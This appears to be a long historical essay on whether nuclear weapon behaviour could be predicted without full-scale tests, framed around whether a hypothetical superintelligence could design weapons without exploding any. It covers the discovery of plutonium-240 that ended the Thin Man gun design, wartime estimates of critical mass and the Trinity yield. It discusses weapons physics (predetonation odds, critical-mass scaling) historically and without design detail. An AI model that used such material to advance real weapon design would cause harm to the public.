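# Surprises revealed by testing in the history of nuclear weapons, and what they imply for a superintelligence

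## How weapon behaviour is predicted and what counts as a test

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 nuclear test explosions by eight countries, 1,030 of them by the United States. Designers normally predicted the result of a test beforehand, and their predictions were usually about right. Occasionally they were badly wrong, as in 1954, when the American test Castle Bravo released far more energy than its designers expected.

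Some of the best physicists of the 1940s and 1950s helped make the early predictions, and test results still surprised them. A superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, might try to design weapons without ever exploding one. Whether it could avoid similar surprises depends on what caused them. Some may have come from missing reasoning, where the facts were available but nobody drew the inference or did the calculation. Others may have come from missing data, where no reasoner could have foreseen the result without a measurement that nobody had yet made. Telling the two apart requires a little physics and a clear definition of "test".

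### Fission, fusion and yield

An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, and the number of protons determines which element it is. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. Isotopes of an element are chemically almost identical, but their nuclei can behave very differently. Neutrons of any energy can split uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The much more common uranium-238 hardly splits unless the neutron is fast.

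This splitting is called fission. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler worked out the liquid-drop picture of it in 1939, and *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (Hayes, 2017) still treats that picture as the basis of the subject. An absorbed neutron makes the nucleus wobble like a drop of water, and sometimes the drop stretches far enough to break in two. The break releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The multiplication factor *k* is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. If *k* is below one, the chain reaction dies out. If *k* is one, the reaction is steady, or "critical", as in a reactor. A bomb needs *k* above one from the neutrons that fission emits immediately, without help from those emitted later, which reactors use for control.

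Because this growth compounds, a chain that doubles each generation has thirteen times as many neutrons after fifty generations as one that multiplies by 1.9. The real calculation is more complicated, because the material blows apart while the chain is running, but the arithmetic gives some idea of why designers cared so much about small errors.

Fusion is the joining of light nuclei, in practice mostly deuterium and tritium, the heavy isotopes of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other electrically, so fusion needs very high temperature and density. A fission explosion can supply both, and in a thermonuclear weapon it sets off a large fusion stage. The glossary in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) distinguishes this from a boosted fission weapon, in which a small amount of fusion mainly supplies extra neutrons for more fission.

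Yield is the energy an explosion releases, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons) of TNT. The Mike device, which the United States exploded in 1952, had a yield of 10.4 megatons.

Predetonation, which Hayes calls pre-initiation, happens when a stray neutron starts the chain reaction before a fission weapon has finished bringing its material from a safe arrangement into an explosive one. The early energy release pushes the material apart and wastes most of the possible yield. Stray neutrons can come from spontaneous fission, in which nuclei split without any outside trigger. The threat of predetonation ended the wartime American plan for a gun-type plutonium bomb. A fizzle is any nuclear explosion whose yield falls far below the designers' prediction. Predetonation can cause a fizzle, but so can a faulty design.

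### From measured constants to a predicted yield

Designers predict a weapon's yield by putting measured constants into equations, simplifying the equations enough to solve them, and then computing the result. An error can enter at any of these steps.

The constants come from laboratory measurements. The most important is the cross-section, which expresses the likelihood of a nuclear reaction as a target area, measured in barns. Designers also need the number of neutrons per fission, the energies of those neutrons, and each material's equation of state, which relates its pressure, density and temperature. The equation of state is hard to measure under the extreme conditions inside a weapon.

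A wrong constant can make an otherwise sound calculation badly inaccurate. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls greatly underestimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would require. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) traces the mistake to the fission cross-section, which they took as 10 barns. The modern value is about 1.2. A 1939 paper they knew of contained a measurement implying roughly 0.4 barns, and James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron (not the author of the 2021 paper), noticed the discrepancy. He also suspected that 0.4 was too low, since the nucleus itself presents an area of about 1.7 barns, and he set up a programme to measure the cross-section. Careful reading could have brought the figure down from 10 barns to around one, but a more accurate value required measurements with a cyclotron.

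The equations are a separate source of error because they include only the processes that somebody wrote into them. An omitted process contributes nothing to the answer, however precise the constants are. *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies review of how American laboratories judge weapons they no longer explode, lists unmodelled phenomena first among the limits of weapon simulations. These include both phenomena that experts already suspect are important and ones that nobody has recognised. The equations also describe the weapon as designed, which differs slightly from the weapon the factory makes.

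Predictions also rely on approximations. The wartime physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, used a formula for critical mass that treated all neutrons as having the same energy. With modern constants, Chadwick found that the formula gave a value about 20% higher than a modern simulation, which is fairly accurate for such a simple formula. Today's weapon codes are far more detailed, but they also approximate. Where the physics is poorly understood, the laboratories adjust parameters, known as knobs, to match the results of past explosions.

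Computation adds its own errors. A computer divides space and time into small cells, and the answer should stop changing as the cells shrink. In 2009 even the most advanced supercomputers lacked the memory and speed to reach that point with the best available physics models. Codes also contain bugs. The National Academies warned that the laboratories did not estimate these errors separately, so they could blame the physics for a discrepancy caused by the numerical method.

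A correct prediction is weaker evidence than it looks that the calculation behind it was sound. The early Los Alamos estimates of critical mass were close to the final ones, which Chadwick attributes to a "lucky coincidence of canceling errors", because the assumed cross-sections were too high and the assumed number of neutrons per fission was too low. Correcting only one error would have made the prediction worse.

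How much damage a given error does depends on where the design sits. If a result *R* varies smoothly with an input *x*, then a small error Δ*x* produces a proportionate error in the result:

Δ*R* ≈ (∂*R*/∂*x*) Δ*x*

In *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2005), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, uses a petrol engine to show where prediction becomes unreliable. A strong spark lights the fuel, and making the spark slightly stronger barely changes the energy released. Below some threshold, the fuel does not light at all. Close to that threshold, a region JASON calls a cliff, a tiny error in the spark's energy can determine whether the fuel lights. Thermonuclear weapons have at least one such cliff, because the fission explosion must reach a minimum yield before the fusion stage will work. A small calculation error can therefore make a design near that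 minimum fizzle, even though a design with plenty of margin would tolerate a larger one.

### What counts as a test

In late October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Many people took this to mean explosions, which the country had not carried out since 1992. *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said he expected "noncritical explosions", which test the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear blast. The term was already ambiguous before this. The National Research Council had to add a note to its 2009 review saying that "nuclear test" there meant a nuclear explosion. The word "test" covers at least four activities, which differ enormously in scale.

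The smallest kind of test is a measurement on a tiny sample. Physicists put the sample in a beam of neutrons and count what comes out, or watch it for spontaneous fission. Los Alamos received four dismantled university accelerators in 1943 and developed methods for extremely small samples, because enriched uranium and plutonium hardly existed yet. Without a nuclear explosion, this work reduced the uncertainties in the nuclear data, which Chadwick reports often exceeded 25–50% at the start of the project and were often below 5–10% by 1945.

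A critical assembly is a larger experiment, using enough fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to reach or approach *k* = 1 under controlled conditions, without an explosion. It checks many constants together. If the calculated *k* disagrees with the measured one, something in the data or the method is wrong, though the assembly alone may not show what. Los Alamos didn't have enough material to begin most of this work until late 1944 or 1945, so most of the design work on the first bombs relied on the small-sample measurements.

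The next category is explosive experiments without a nuclear yield. Some use conventional explosives to study how materials move and compress. Subcritical experiments include fissile material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Explosive experiments can also serve purposes other than weapon design. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel surrounded by seismometers and other sensors. NNSA (2026) said the aim was to check the models it uses to detect other countries' underground explosions, particularly those in large cavities that muffle the shock.

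A full-scale test is the detonation of a complete nuclear device. It is the only one of the four that brings all the conditions of a weapon together, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits it. NTI points out that the United States never relied on such explosions alone. They also provide limited information. JASON noted that instruments at American underground tests mostly recorded overall quantities such as yield. Designers can tell from a wrong yield that they have made a mistake, but not necessarily where. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON on the Physics of Nuclear Weapons* describes a later JASON study, from 2011, which found that much was still unknown or imperfectly understood after more than 1,000 American explosions.

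"Revealed by testing" can therefore mean any of these, and the argument about superintelligence depends on which is meant. Suppose an explosion exposed a surprise that a week's work on a small sample would have exposed earlier. That is evidence that a reasoner needs a laboratory, but hardly any evidence that it needs full-scale tests. Only surprises that no smaller test would have caught can show that full-scale tests are indispensable.

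### Known and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is a quantity that designers know they have not measured. The research programme Los Alamos drew up in spring 1943 was largely a list of these. A designer can put a range on a known unknown, carry it through the calculation, and leave enough margin to cover it, but the range may be too narrow. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, put the uranium-235 fission cross-section at 2 barns with an uncertainty of 0.5, and the modern value lies outside that range.

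An unknown unknown is a process that nobody has thought to include in a model. Nobody can put a range on its effect, so a designer can only guess how much margin it requires. The National Academies call comparison with experiment the only way to quantify the gap between a model and the laws of nature. But there is no clear method for working out how far even a good record of comparisons applies to an experiment nobody has done yet.

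Unknown unknowns also lurk in the measured constants. Capote, Badikov and colleagues (2019), in *Unrecognized Sources of Uncertainties (USU) in Experimental Nuclear Data*, write a measured value *y* as

*y* = *μ* + *ε* + *η* + *δ*

where *μ* is the true value, *ε* the random error from counting a finite number of events, *η* the error from effects that the experimenters know about, such as the efficiency of their detector, and *δ* the error from causes they have not recognised. Repeating the measurement shrinks *ε*. It does nothing to a *δ* that every experiment shares. If all the published values are off by the same factor, they will agree nicely with one another, and an evaluator who looks only at those values has no way to suspect the problem.

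This seems to be a limit on reasoning alone, since a superintelligence that had read every paper would still have the same consistent but wrong numbers. But Capote and colleagues describe two fairly modest ways to find such errors, neither of which requires a bomb. One is to use the data to calculate the behaviour of a whole system, such as a reactor, and compare the result with the real system's behaviour. The other is to measure the same quantity by a completely different method.

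Some nasty surprises came from known risks, and JASON gives the Space Shuttle as an example. NASA once put the chance of a fatal crash at one in a hundred thousand, and then lost two Shuttles. JASON judged that the experts had known about the risks and chosen to ignore them.

After informal conversations with people from the weapons laboratories, JASON guessed that about 24 of "nearly 1200" American nuclear tests, or about 2%, had confounded the experts. In some of these the yield was not what the experts had predicted, and in others there was a nuclear yield where they had predicted none. Using the Arms Control Association's lower count of American tests would raise the rate only slightly. JASON had not gone through the records, and it suggested that an outside historian do so. Some of the tests deliberately explored uncertain territory, which would push the rate up, but the estimate leaves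 out every surprise that turned up in a laboratory before anyone built the device.

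## Plutonium-240 and the abandoned plutonium gun

JASON's estimate leaves out a surprise that forced the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, to abandon one of its main weapon designs. In the spring of 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from a reactor underwent spontaneous fission much faster than the plutonium they had studied before. They learned this from a tiny sample, more than a year before the first nuclear explosion.

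### The plan for Thin Man

Los Alamos opened in 1943 with two possible bomb materials. Physicists understood uranium-235 fairly well, but separating it from uranium-238 took enormous factories. Plutonium was easier to obtain in principle, because a reactor could make it from uranium-238 and chemists could then separate the two, since they are different elements. But Berkeley scientists had discovered plutonium only around the turn of 1941, and Chadwick writes that in 1943 the laboratory could still only guess at many of plutonium's properties.

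The laboratory planned to use both materials in a gun that would fire one piece into another. Each piece would be too small to sustain a chain reaction by itself, but the two together would be large enough to explode. Work on the plutonium version, called Thin Man, began as soon as the laboratory did, according to *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (Morgan, 2021). The main alternative was implosion, a fast inward compression of the material. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's official wartime history, explains that Los Alamos treated implosion as a standby for the first six months.

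A gun is slow by nuclear standards, so a stray neutron has time to cause predetonation. The first staff at Los Alamos knew this from the start, because the physicist Robert Serber covered it in his introductory lectures in April 1943. The laboratory's anniversary article *New Weapons Laboratory Gives Birth to the "Gadget"* summarises those lectures.

Some stray neutrons came from impurities. A gram of plutonium emits about two billion alpha particles (helium nuclei) per second, and an alpha particle that hits a light element left in the metal can knock out a neutron. Chemists could reduce the number of these neutrons by making the plutonium extremely pure, and by the summer of 1944 they had nearly reached their purity target. Spontaneous fission was potentially worse, because its neutrons came from the plutonium itself and chemical purification could not remove them.

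### Segrè's counting experiments

Emilio Segrè, a physicist who had left fascist Italy for Berkeley, and a few of his graduate students had the job of measuring spontaneous fission. Two Soviet physicists, K. A. Petrzhak and G. N. Flerov, had discovered the process in uranium only in 1940, after an American attempt had failed to detect it.

Segrè's group began with plutonium from a Berkeley cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. By late June 1943 they had shown that it underwent no more than 18 spontaneous fissions per gram per hour, which was acceptable for a gun. Another Los Alamos anniversary article, *Emilio Segre' Leads the Research on Spontaneous Fission*, describes how delicate the work was. The detectors counted more events by day than by night, and the physicists suspected the cellos playing in the next room. The cause was the daytime lighting, and leaving a torch on at night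 raised the night count to match.

That June, Los Alamos received a report that Frédéric Joliot, working in occupied Paris, had detected neutrons coming from polonium, another strong alpha emitter. The laboratory's scientists suspected that impurities were the cause. But if Joliot was right and plutonium also emitted neutrons, it might be useless for a bomb, so the governing board gave Segrè whatever he needed to find out.

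His group had just moved to Los Alamos and wanted to get away from the radiation and electrical noise of the main site, so they set up in a log cabin in a canyon 14 miles away and drove there each day by jeep. The introduction to the technical history *Critical Assembly* (Hoddeson and Westfall, 2010) describes three graduate students working in a cabin full of electronics.

*Spontaneous Fission* (Segrè, 1950) describes the method. Segrè's group spread a thin layer of plutonium on a platinum disc and put it in a gas-filled chamber. When a nucleus split, its fragments tore electrons from the gas and produced an electrical pulse 10 to 20 times as large as the pulse from an alpha particle. But alpha particles were vastly more common, and several arriving almost together could look like a fission. The group used fast electronics to separate the pulses, and ran the electronics on batteries to avoid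 interference. To check that the equipment recorded no false fissions, they tested it with polonium samples that emitted even more alpha particles than the plutonium did.

As a further improvement, Otto Frisch suggested covering part of the sample with a perforated metal screen. The screen blocked alpha particles that left at shallow angles, the source of much of the trouble. A Los Alamos follow-up report, *Further Investigation of Spontaneous Fission in Plutonium*, estimated that a screened sample of about 600 micrograms would give one false count per century.

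Cosmic rays caused a different error. They produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and these were splitting uranium-235 nuclei in the detectors. Some fissions that had looked spontaneous were not, so the true spontaneous rate was lower than measured. *Early Progress*, part of an online history of the Manhattan Project, dates this first, welcome surprise from the cabin to December 1943 and says that it allowed a slower, shorter and lighter uranium gun that could use uranium of lower purity.

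For cyclotron-made plutonium, the group eventually counted 12 fissions in about 10,000 hours of observation. That is about 36 per gram per hour, twice the limit reported in June 1943, although with only 12 events the statistical uncertainty is nearly 30%. Either figure was low enough for Thin Man. The low rate also made the work slow, because the early Los Alamos equipment could handle samples of about 20 micrograms, and a sample that size would undergo roughly one spontaneous fission every two months.

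### How a reactor makes plutonium-240

Los Alamos received its first sample of reactor-made plutonium on 5 April 1944. *Atomic number 94* (Grant, 2021) traces the sample to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the site of the experimental X-10 reactor. Chadwick reports that its spontaneous fission rate was five times higher than expected. The official history says this plutonium arrived in the summer, but Morgan also gives April, and Hoddeson and Westfall describe the students puzzling over a startling oscilloscope trace that spring. The summer date may reflect the confirmation of the result in July.

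The cause was a heavier isotope, plutonium-240. In a reactor, a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron and becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. While the plutonium is still in the reactor, more neutrons strike it. Many of the nuclei they hit split, but some keep the neutron, release the extra energy as gamma radiation and become plutonium-240.

Since each plutonium-240 nucleus needs two absorptions, its share depends on how long the uranium has been in the reactor. Let Φ be the total neutron exposure, meaning the number of neutrons that have crossed each unit of area. While the exposure is modest, the amount of plutonium-239 grows in proportion to Φ and the amount of plutonium-240 in proportion to Φ². Dividing one by the other gives

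*N*₂₄₀ / *N*₂₃₉ ≈ ½ *σ* Φ

where *σ* is the cross-section for plutonium-239 to absorb a neutron without splitting. The half is there because the plutonium builds up gradually, so that an average nucleus has been present for only half of the exposure. Doubling the exposure doubles the share of plutonium-240.

The cyclotron samples had been exposed to far fewer neutrons, so hardly any of their nuclei had absorbed a second one. Segrè's earlier measurements were therefore accurate for those samples but did not apply to the reactor plutonium intended for the bomb.

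Later work at Los Alamos confirmed the explanation. *Further Investigation of Spontaneous Fission in Plutonium* reports that a mass spectrograph, which sorts atoms by mass, detected plutonium-240 directly. In samples from Hanford, the site of the full-scale production reactors in Washington State, the spontaneous fission rate rose in proportion to neutron exposure, as expected if the isotope responsible forms by two successive neutron absorptions. Plutonium-238, the other obvious candidate, accounted for less than 1% of the fissions.

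Published accounts disagree about how much plutonium-240 there was and where the sample came from. *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026) gives a share of 18–20% and introduces the finding in a passage on Hanford. Hanford cannot have supplied the sample, because its first reactor did not start up until September 1944, after the spring date given in *Critical Assembly*, and Los Alamos received nothing from it until February 1945.

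The share is almost certainly wrong as well. Segrè's own report lists spontaneous fission in plutonium-240 as "observed", with no rate or percentage. But the follow-up measurements found about 0.12% plutonium-240 in Oak Ridge plutonium that had gone back into the reactor for extra exposure, and about 1% in Hanford's production material. They also put the rate for pure plutonium-240 at 1.66 million fissions per gram per hour, about 46,000 times the 36 that Segrè found for cyclotron plutonium. If 36 was the expected rate, a fivefold increase needed only about 0.009% plutonium-240. A share of 19% would have raised the rate almost 9,000-fold.

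### What the extra neutrons did to a gun

Suppose, with a number invented for the purpose, that an average of 0.2 stray neutrons appear while a gun brings its plutonium together. If they appear independently of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of getting exactly *n* of them when the average is *λ*:

*P*(*n*) = *λ*ⁿ e^(−*λ*) / *n*!

The gun is certain to avoid predetonation only if *n* is zero, which has a probability of e^(−*λ*). When *λ* is 0.2, that probability is 82%. At five times the rate, *λ* is 1 and the probability drops to 37%. With no change to its design, a gun that would probably have worked now has a good chance of fizzling.

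The average *λ* is the rate of stray neutrons multiplied by the time the gun takes to assemble the plutonium. To get back to 82%, the designers would have had to assemble it five times as fast. *Technical Review to August 1944* notes that a gun's weight rises with the square of the speed it has to produce, so this gun would have weighed about 25 times as much. Thin Man was already close to the limit of standard gun design, and an aircraft had to carry it.

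This is a simplified picture. Spontaneous fission releases neutrons in bursts, so only the fissions occur independently, not the individual neutrons. Segrè's journal article *Spontaneous Fission* (1952) gives an average of 2.2 neutrons per fission for uranium-238. Segrè's group checked the independence of the fissions on 141 uranium fissions, which fitted the Poisson distribution well. Some stray neutrons also escape without starting a chain reaction. Others come from impurities, and more spontaneous fission doesn't increase their number.

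The simplification matters less because the spontaneous fission rate would rise well beyond fivefold. The Oak Ridge sample had received a fairly light exposure, and the bombs would use plutonium from Hanford. With 1% plutonium-240, that plutonium would have a spontaneous fission rate about 460 times that of the cyclotron samples. In the invented example, *λ* would be 92, and the chance of no stray neutrons would be around one in 10⁴⁰. Different assumptions about the baseline would change that chance enormously but would not make the gun any more usable.

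Los Alamos had to make this projection before any Hanford plutonium existed. According to the official history, the neutron background expected from full-power production required a speed far beyond what the plutonium gun could reach. The decision therefore depended on this projection as well as on a measurement.

### The decision to stop

One way to save Thin Man was to remove the plutonium-240. Chemical methods couldn't separate it from plutonium-239, because both are plutonium. Separating them would have required another huge isotope-separation plant, like those already under construction for uranium, and according to the official history there was hardly time to build one before the bomb was due.

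Work on the plutonium gun stopped on 17 July 1944. That left implosion, which would bring the plutonium together much faster than any gun and so give stray neutrons less time to start the chain reaction too early. *Elimination of Thin Man*, from the same online history as *Early Progress*, says that implosion "looked like a long shot" that summer. On 20 July, Robert Oppenheimer told the laboratory's administrative board that "all possible priority should be given to the implosion program." The order, quoted in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), also protected work on the uranium gun.

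Oppenheimer then reorganised the laboratory. He moved implosion from the Ordnance Division, whose facilities and staff had been built up for work on guns, to two new divisions that formally began on 14 August. Robert Bacher, the former head of the Physics Division, led the Gadget Division, which studied how the weapon would behave. George Kistiakowsky led the Explosives Division.

In October 1943 the governing board had already decided to strengthen the implosion programme, because theoretical work suggested that implosion had advantages unrelated to plutonium-240. By the end of that year it had the same priority as the gun, at least officially. But by April 1944 the experiments had mostly shown how hard implosion would be. Without this earlier work, the results from the cabin might have ruled out a plutonium bomb during the war.

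The change also disrupted the schedule. On 7 August General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave the Army's chief of staff a new timetable. He expected implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well and, with more confidence, a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945. Implosion's complexity was also a major reason for the Trinity test, the first full-scale test, in July 1945.

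Some of the abandoned work turned out to be useful. The uranium gun could be slower than Thin Man, so engineers who had already shown that a high-speed gun worked had few new problems to solve. The chemists' work on purifying plutonium was less useful. Implosion could tolerate more stray neutrons, so the laboratory relaxed the purity standard at about the time the chemists could finally meet it.

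### What Los Alamos had foreseen

The presence of plutonium-240 should not have surprised anyone. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist whose team had discovered plutonium, had warned that long irradiation would turn some plutonium-239 into plutonium-240 and make predetonation more likely. The anniversary article on Segrè says that several researchers raised this possibility, and that a share of only 1% could do serious harm if the isotope had a high spontaneous fission rate.

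Los Alamos reached the same conclusion by another route. Physicists there were measuring how uranium-235 responds to slow neutrons, for a uranium hydride bomb that the laboratory later gave up. They found sharp peaks at certain energies. In theory, these peaks implied that a nucleus would often absorb a neutron without splitting. If plutonium-239 did the same, reactors must be making plutonium-240. According to the official history, the first reactor-made sample verified both the existence of the isotope and "the fear that it might be a strong spontaneous fissioner".

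*A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission* (Bernstein, 2007) is a letter correcting an obituary of Owen Chamberlain, one of Segrè's students. The obituary had described the initial rates of spontaneous fission as unexpectedly high. Bernstein replies that physicists expected high rates but were surprised by how much plutonium-240 reactor plutonium contained.

He seems to be right that the amount was hard to foresee. It depends on the cross-section *σ* in the formula above, and experiments didn't show until the laboratory's first year or so that this kind of absorption was significant in uranium-235 and even greater in plutonium-239.

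I would be less confident about the other half of his correction if it means that anyone knew the rate.

He likens plutonium-240 to uranium-238, which also has a "high" rate of spontaneous fission. But by Segrè's figures, uranium-238 undergoes only about 25 spontaneous fissions per gram per hour, fewer than cyclotron-made plutonium, while plutonium-240 undergoes 1.66 million. A designer could have had reason to worry from the comparison, but could not have used it to decide whether to cancel a weapon.

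Physicists could not calculate the missing number from theory either. Bohr and Wheeler had explained spontaneous fission as a quantum effect in which a nucleus occasionally leaks through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. The rate depends exponentially on the barrier's height and width, so a modest error in either produces a very large error in the rate. Segrè's report compares the measurements with calculations by the physicist Louis Turner, who had adjusted his formula to give the right answer for uranium-238. For plutonium-239, the formula gave a rate about two million times too high.

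Theory could not predict the spontaneous fission rate, but physicists could measure it by counting fissions in samples of a milligram or less. If Segrè's group had missed the problem in April 1944, laboratory measurements of the first Hanford plutonium would have shown it far more clearly in February 1945, before Trinity. Firing a complete Thin Man would have been a worse way to find out. The designers would have seen a fizzle, and would then have had to work out whether the cause was the gun, the purity of the metal or an isotope they had never measured.

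## Predictions that held without an earlier full-scale test

After cancelling the plutonium gun, Los Alamos finished the uranium gun bomb, Little Boy, which the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945. It worked, though nobody had exploded a bomb of that design before. A history that covered only surprises would omit such successes and make weapon design look less predictable than it was. But some of the successes followed years of measurement and others depended partly on luck, so they are not equally good evidence that a superintelligence could get a weapon right the first time.

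### The critical mass of uranium-235

A uranium bomb must contain more than one critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. For a bare sphere of pure uranium-235, the critical mass is about 46 kg. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated 0.6 kg, mainly because they used a fission cross-section of 10 barns, which was too large. Chadwick suspects that a Paris experiment misled them. It measured a cross-section of 10 to 11 barns for all collisions between fast neutrons and natural uranium, most of which do not cause fission.

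A wrong cross-section does disproportionate damage here. Apart from a correction factor, the formula that Los Alamos used in 1943 makes the critical mass *M* of a given metal vary as

*M* ∝ 1 / [*σ* *τ* (*ν* − 1)]^(3/2)

where *σ* is the fission cross-section, *τ* is the cross-section for collisions in general (not counting those that barely deflect the neutron) and *ν* is the number of neutrons per fission. Doubling *σ* alone cuts the mass by almost two-thirds. Frisch and Peierls had *τ* too high as well.

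Their mistake may have been fortunate, because it made a bomb look easy to build. The British government took their memorandum seriously, and it helped lead to the MAUD Committee, which studied whether a bomb was feasible. Measurements soon corrected the number. Frisch measured 2.3 barns at Birmingham later in 1940, and by 1941 a group at Liverpool had values between 1.5 and 2.1 barns, depending on the neutron's energy.

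The table gives some of the estimates Chadwick collected, all for a bare sphere. He calculated the 1945 mass himself from the constants Robert Serber used at Los Alamos.

| Date | Estimate | Fission cross-section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Critical mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 1941 | MAUD, "most likely" | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 1941 | MAUD, "pessimistic" | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 |
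| 1943 | Oppenheimer | 1.5 | 2.2 | 60 |
| 1945 | Serber's constants | 1.34 | 2.4 | 66 |
| Today | Modern simulation | 1.24 | 2.57 | 46 |

The wartime measurements were difficult because the experimenter had to know how many neutrons hit the sample as well as how many fissions occurred. Early experiments often disagreed by 30% or more. Physicists at Los Alamos put a thin film containing hydrogen in the same neutron beam and counted the protons knocked out of it. How readily neutrons collide with hydrogen had already been measured, so they could calculate the strength of the beam from the proton count. In 1944 this method gave a fission cross-section of 1.33 barns, with a stated uncertainty of 5% but a true error of about 10%. An earlier result from the Carnegie Institution in Washington, 1.1 barns, agrees exactly with the modern value at that energy, but physicists at the time distrusted it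 because unwanted fast neutrons had contaminated the beam.

Although the constants became much more accurate, the estimate of the critical mass hardly changed between 1943 and 1945, because the early errors had largely cancelled. Oppenheimer's cross-section was 21% too high, while *ν* − 1, the surplus of neutrons per fission, was 24% too low. Their product was within 8% of the modern value. He also seems to have made an arithmetic error, because Chadwick gets 77 kg, not 60, from the constants Oppenheimer listed. Given what physicists knew in 1943, Chadwick calculates that the true mass could have been anywhere from 27 to 270 kg. By 1945 the range had narrowed to 52 to 80 kg, which still excludes the modern figure.

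Experiments with larger pieces of uranium gave a better estimate in 1945, about 51 kg for a bare critical sphere, although physicists did not measure this directly. *Foreword* (Chadwick, 2021), the introduction to a set of papers on wartime Los Alamos, explains that there was too little time and material to assemble such a sphere. The physicists extrapolated from measurements of smaller amounts, or of uranium surrounded by a material that reflected neutrons back into it.

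Predicting that a bomb was possible at all required much less precision. In November 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences could only place the critical mass between 2 and 100 kg, but it still judged a bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". A bomb was physically possible at any value in that range, although the size of the uranium factories depended heavily on the actual value.

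### Why Los Alamos tested one bomb and not the other

Nobody had set off a complete Little Boy before it was used, but Carr writes that Los Alamos had rigorously tested every component and that experiments with the uranium itself had confirmed the design. He calls the odds of a malfunction "astronomically small". A full-scale test would also have used up scarce enriched uranium, and the laboratory could not expect to build a second bomb quickly. The bomb's success owed little to luck, because the designers had measured the important quantities and the gun design was fairly tolerant of error.

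Implosion was much harder to check one part at a time. From late 1944 the laboratory carried out hundreds of experiments on it, but most of the scientists never became confident enough to use the bomb in combat without a full-scale test. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the Trinity test, gave two reasons for testing the bomb first. Going from theory and partial experiments to a working device was an "enormous step", and if the bomb had failed over enemy territory, the Americans would have lost the advantage of surprise and might have handed the enemy a large amount of recoverable plutonium.

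Two days before the Trinity test, the laboratory imploded a copy of the device without plutonium. A first reading of the data suggested that the implosion would be too weak. Hans Bethe, the head of the Theoretical Division, went over the data again within hours and concluded that the real device would probably work, which it did.

### How well anyone predicted Trinity's yield

Trinity worked on 16 July 1945, but the scientists' guesses about its yield had varied widely. In their betting pool, Norman Ramsey chose zero, Bethe 8 kilotons and Edward Teller 45. Isidor Rabi won with 18. These were bets rather than formal forecasts, although Bethe and Richard Feynman had developed a formula for calculating the yield of a fission explosion. Chadwick's *Foreword* describes the yield as higher than many of the scientists had expected.

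How far off the predictions were depends on Trinity's yield, which has been surprisingly hard to establish. The first analysis of the debris gave about 18 kilotons, and the official figure later became 21. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) gives 24.8 ± 2 kilotons.

The method compares the fragments of split nuclei in the debris with the plutonium that did not split. Their ratio gives the fraction of the plutonium that underwent fission, and hence the energy released. But a sample is reliable only if both condensed from the fireball in the same proportions as the explosion left them. In 1945 the results varied by about 20% from one sample to another. Radioactive zirconium was one of the best fragments to measure because it condenses much as plutonium does, but it decays within months, so nobody could measure it again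 later. The official figure of 21 kilotons apparently came from a 1963 reassessment that used data from two similar bombs exploded in 1946.

Selby and colleagues got around this by measuring molybdenum in 13 samples of trinitite, the glass that the explosion made from desert sand. The zirconium had decayed into stable molybdenum, which slightly altered the natural mix of molybdenum isotopes in the glass. The change is typically a few hundredths of a percent, which modern instruments can detect.

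In September 2026, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon estimated in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* that the yield was only 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons. They measured caesium-137 and plutonium in four pieces of trinitite bought from a mineral dealer, and assumed that the same fraction of each had ended up in the glass. They acknowledge that this makes their estimate too low, because caesium is much more volatile than plutonium. They also attribute the result to the plutonium core alone, leaving out fission in the surrounding uranium. In an earlier model, the core produced 14.5 of the 21 kilotons. Their estimate is not a good reason to abandon the 2021 figure, especially since Selby and colleagues had already explained why caesium is a poor guide to the yield.

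If 24.8 kilotons is right, Bethe's bet was too low by a factor of three, Rabi's winning bet was 27% low, and so was the first laboratory measurement. The prediction that the device would explode held, but nobody at the time could have confirmed a yield prediction to better than about 20%. The scientists were also lucky that they had underestimated the yield, because a device that released a third of the expected energy would have been a fizzle.

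### Whether the atmosphere would ignite

One prediction about Trinity had to be right before anyone tested it. In 1942 Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Bethe, and later Emil Konopinski, calculated that it could not. In the hours before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would happen.

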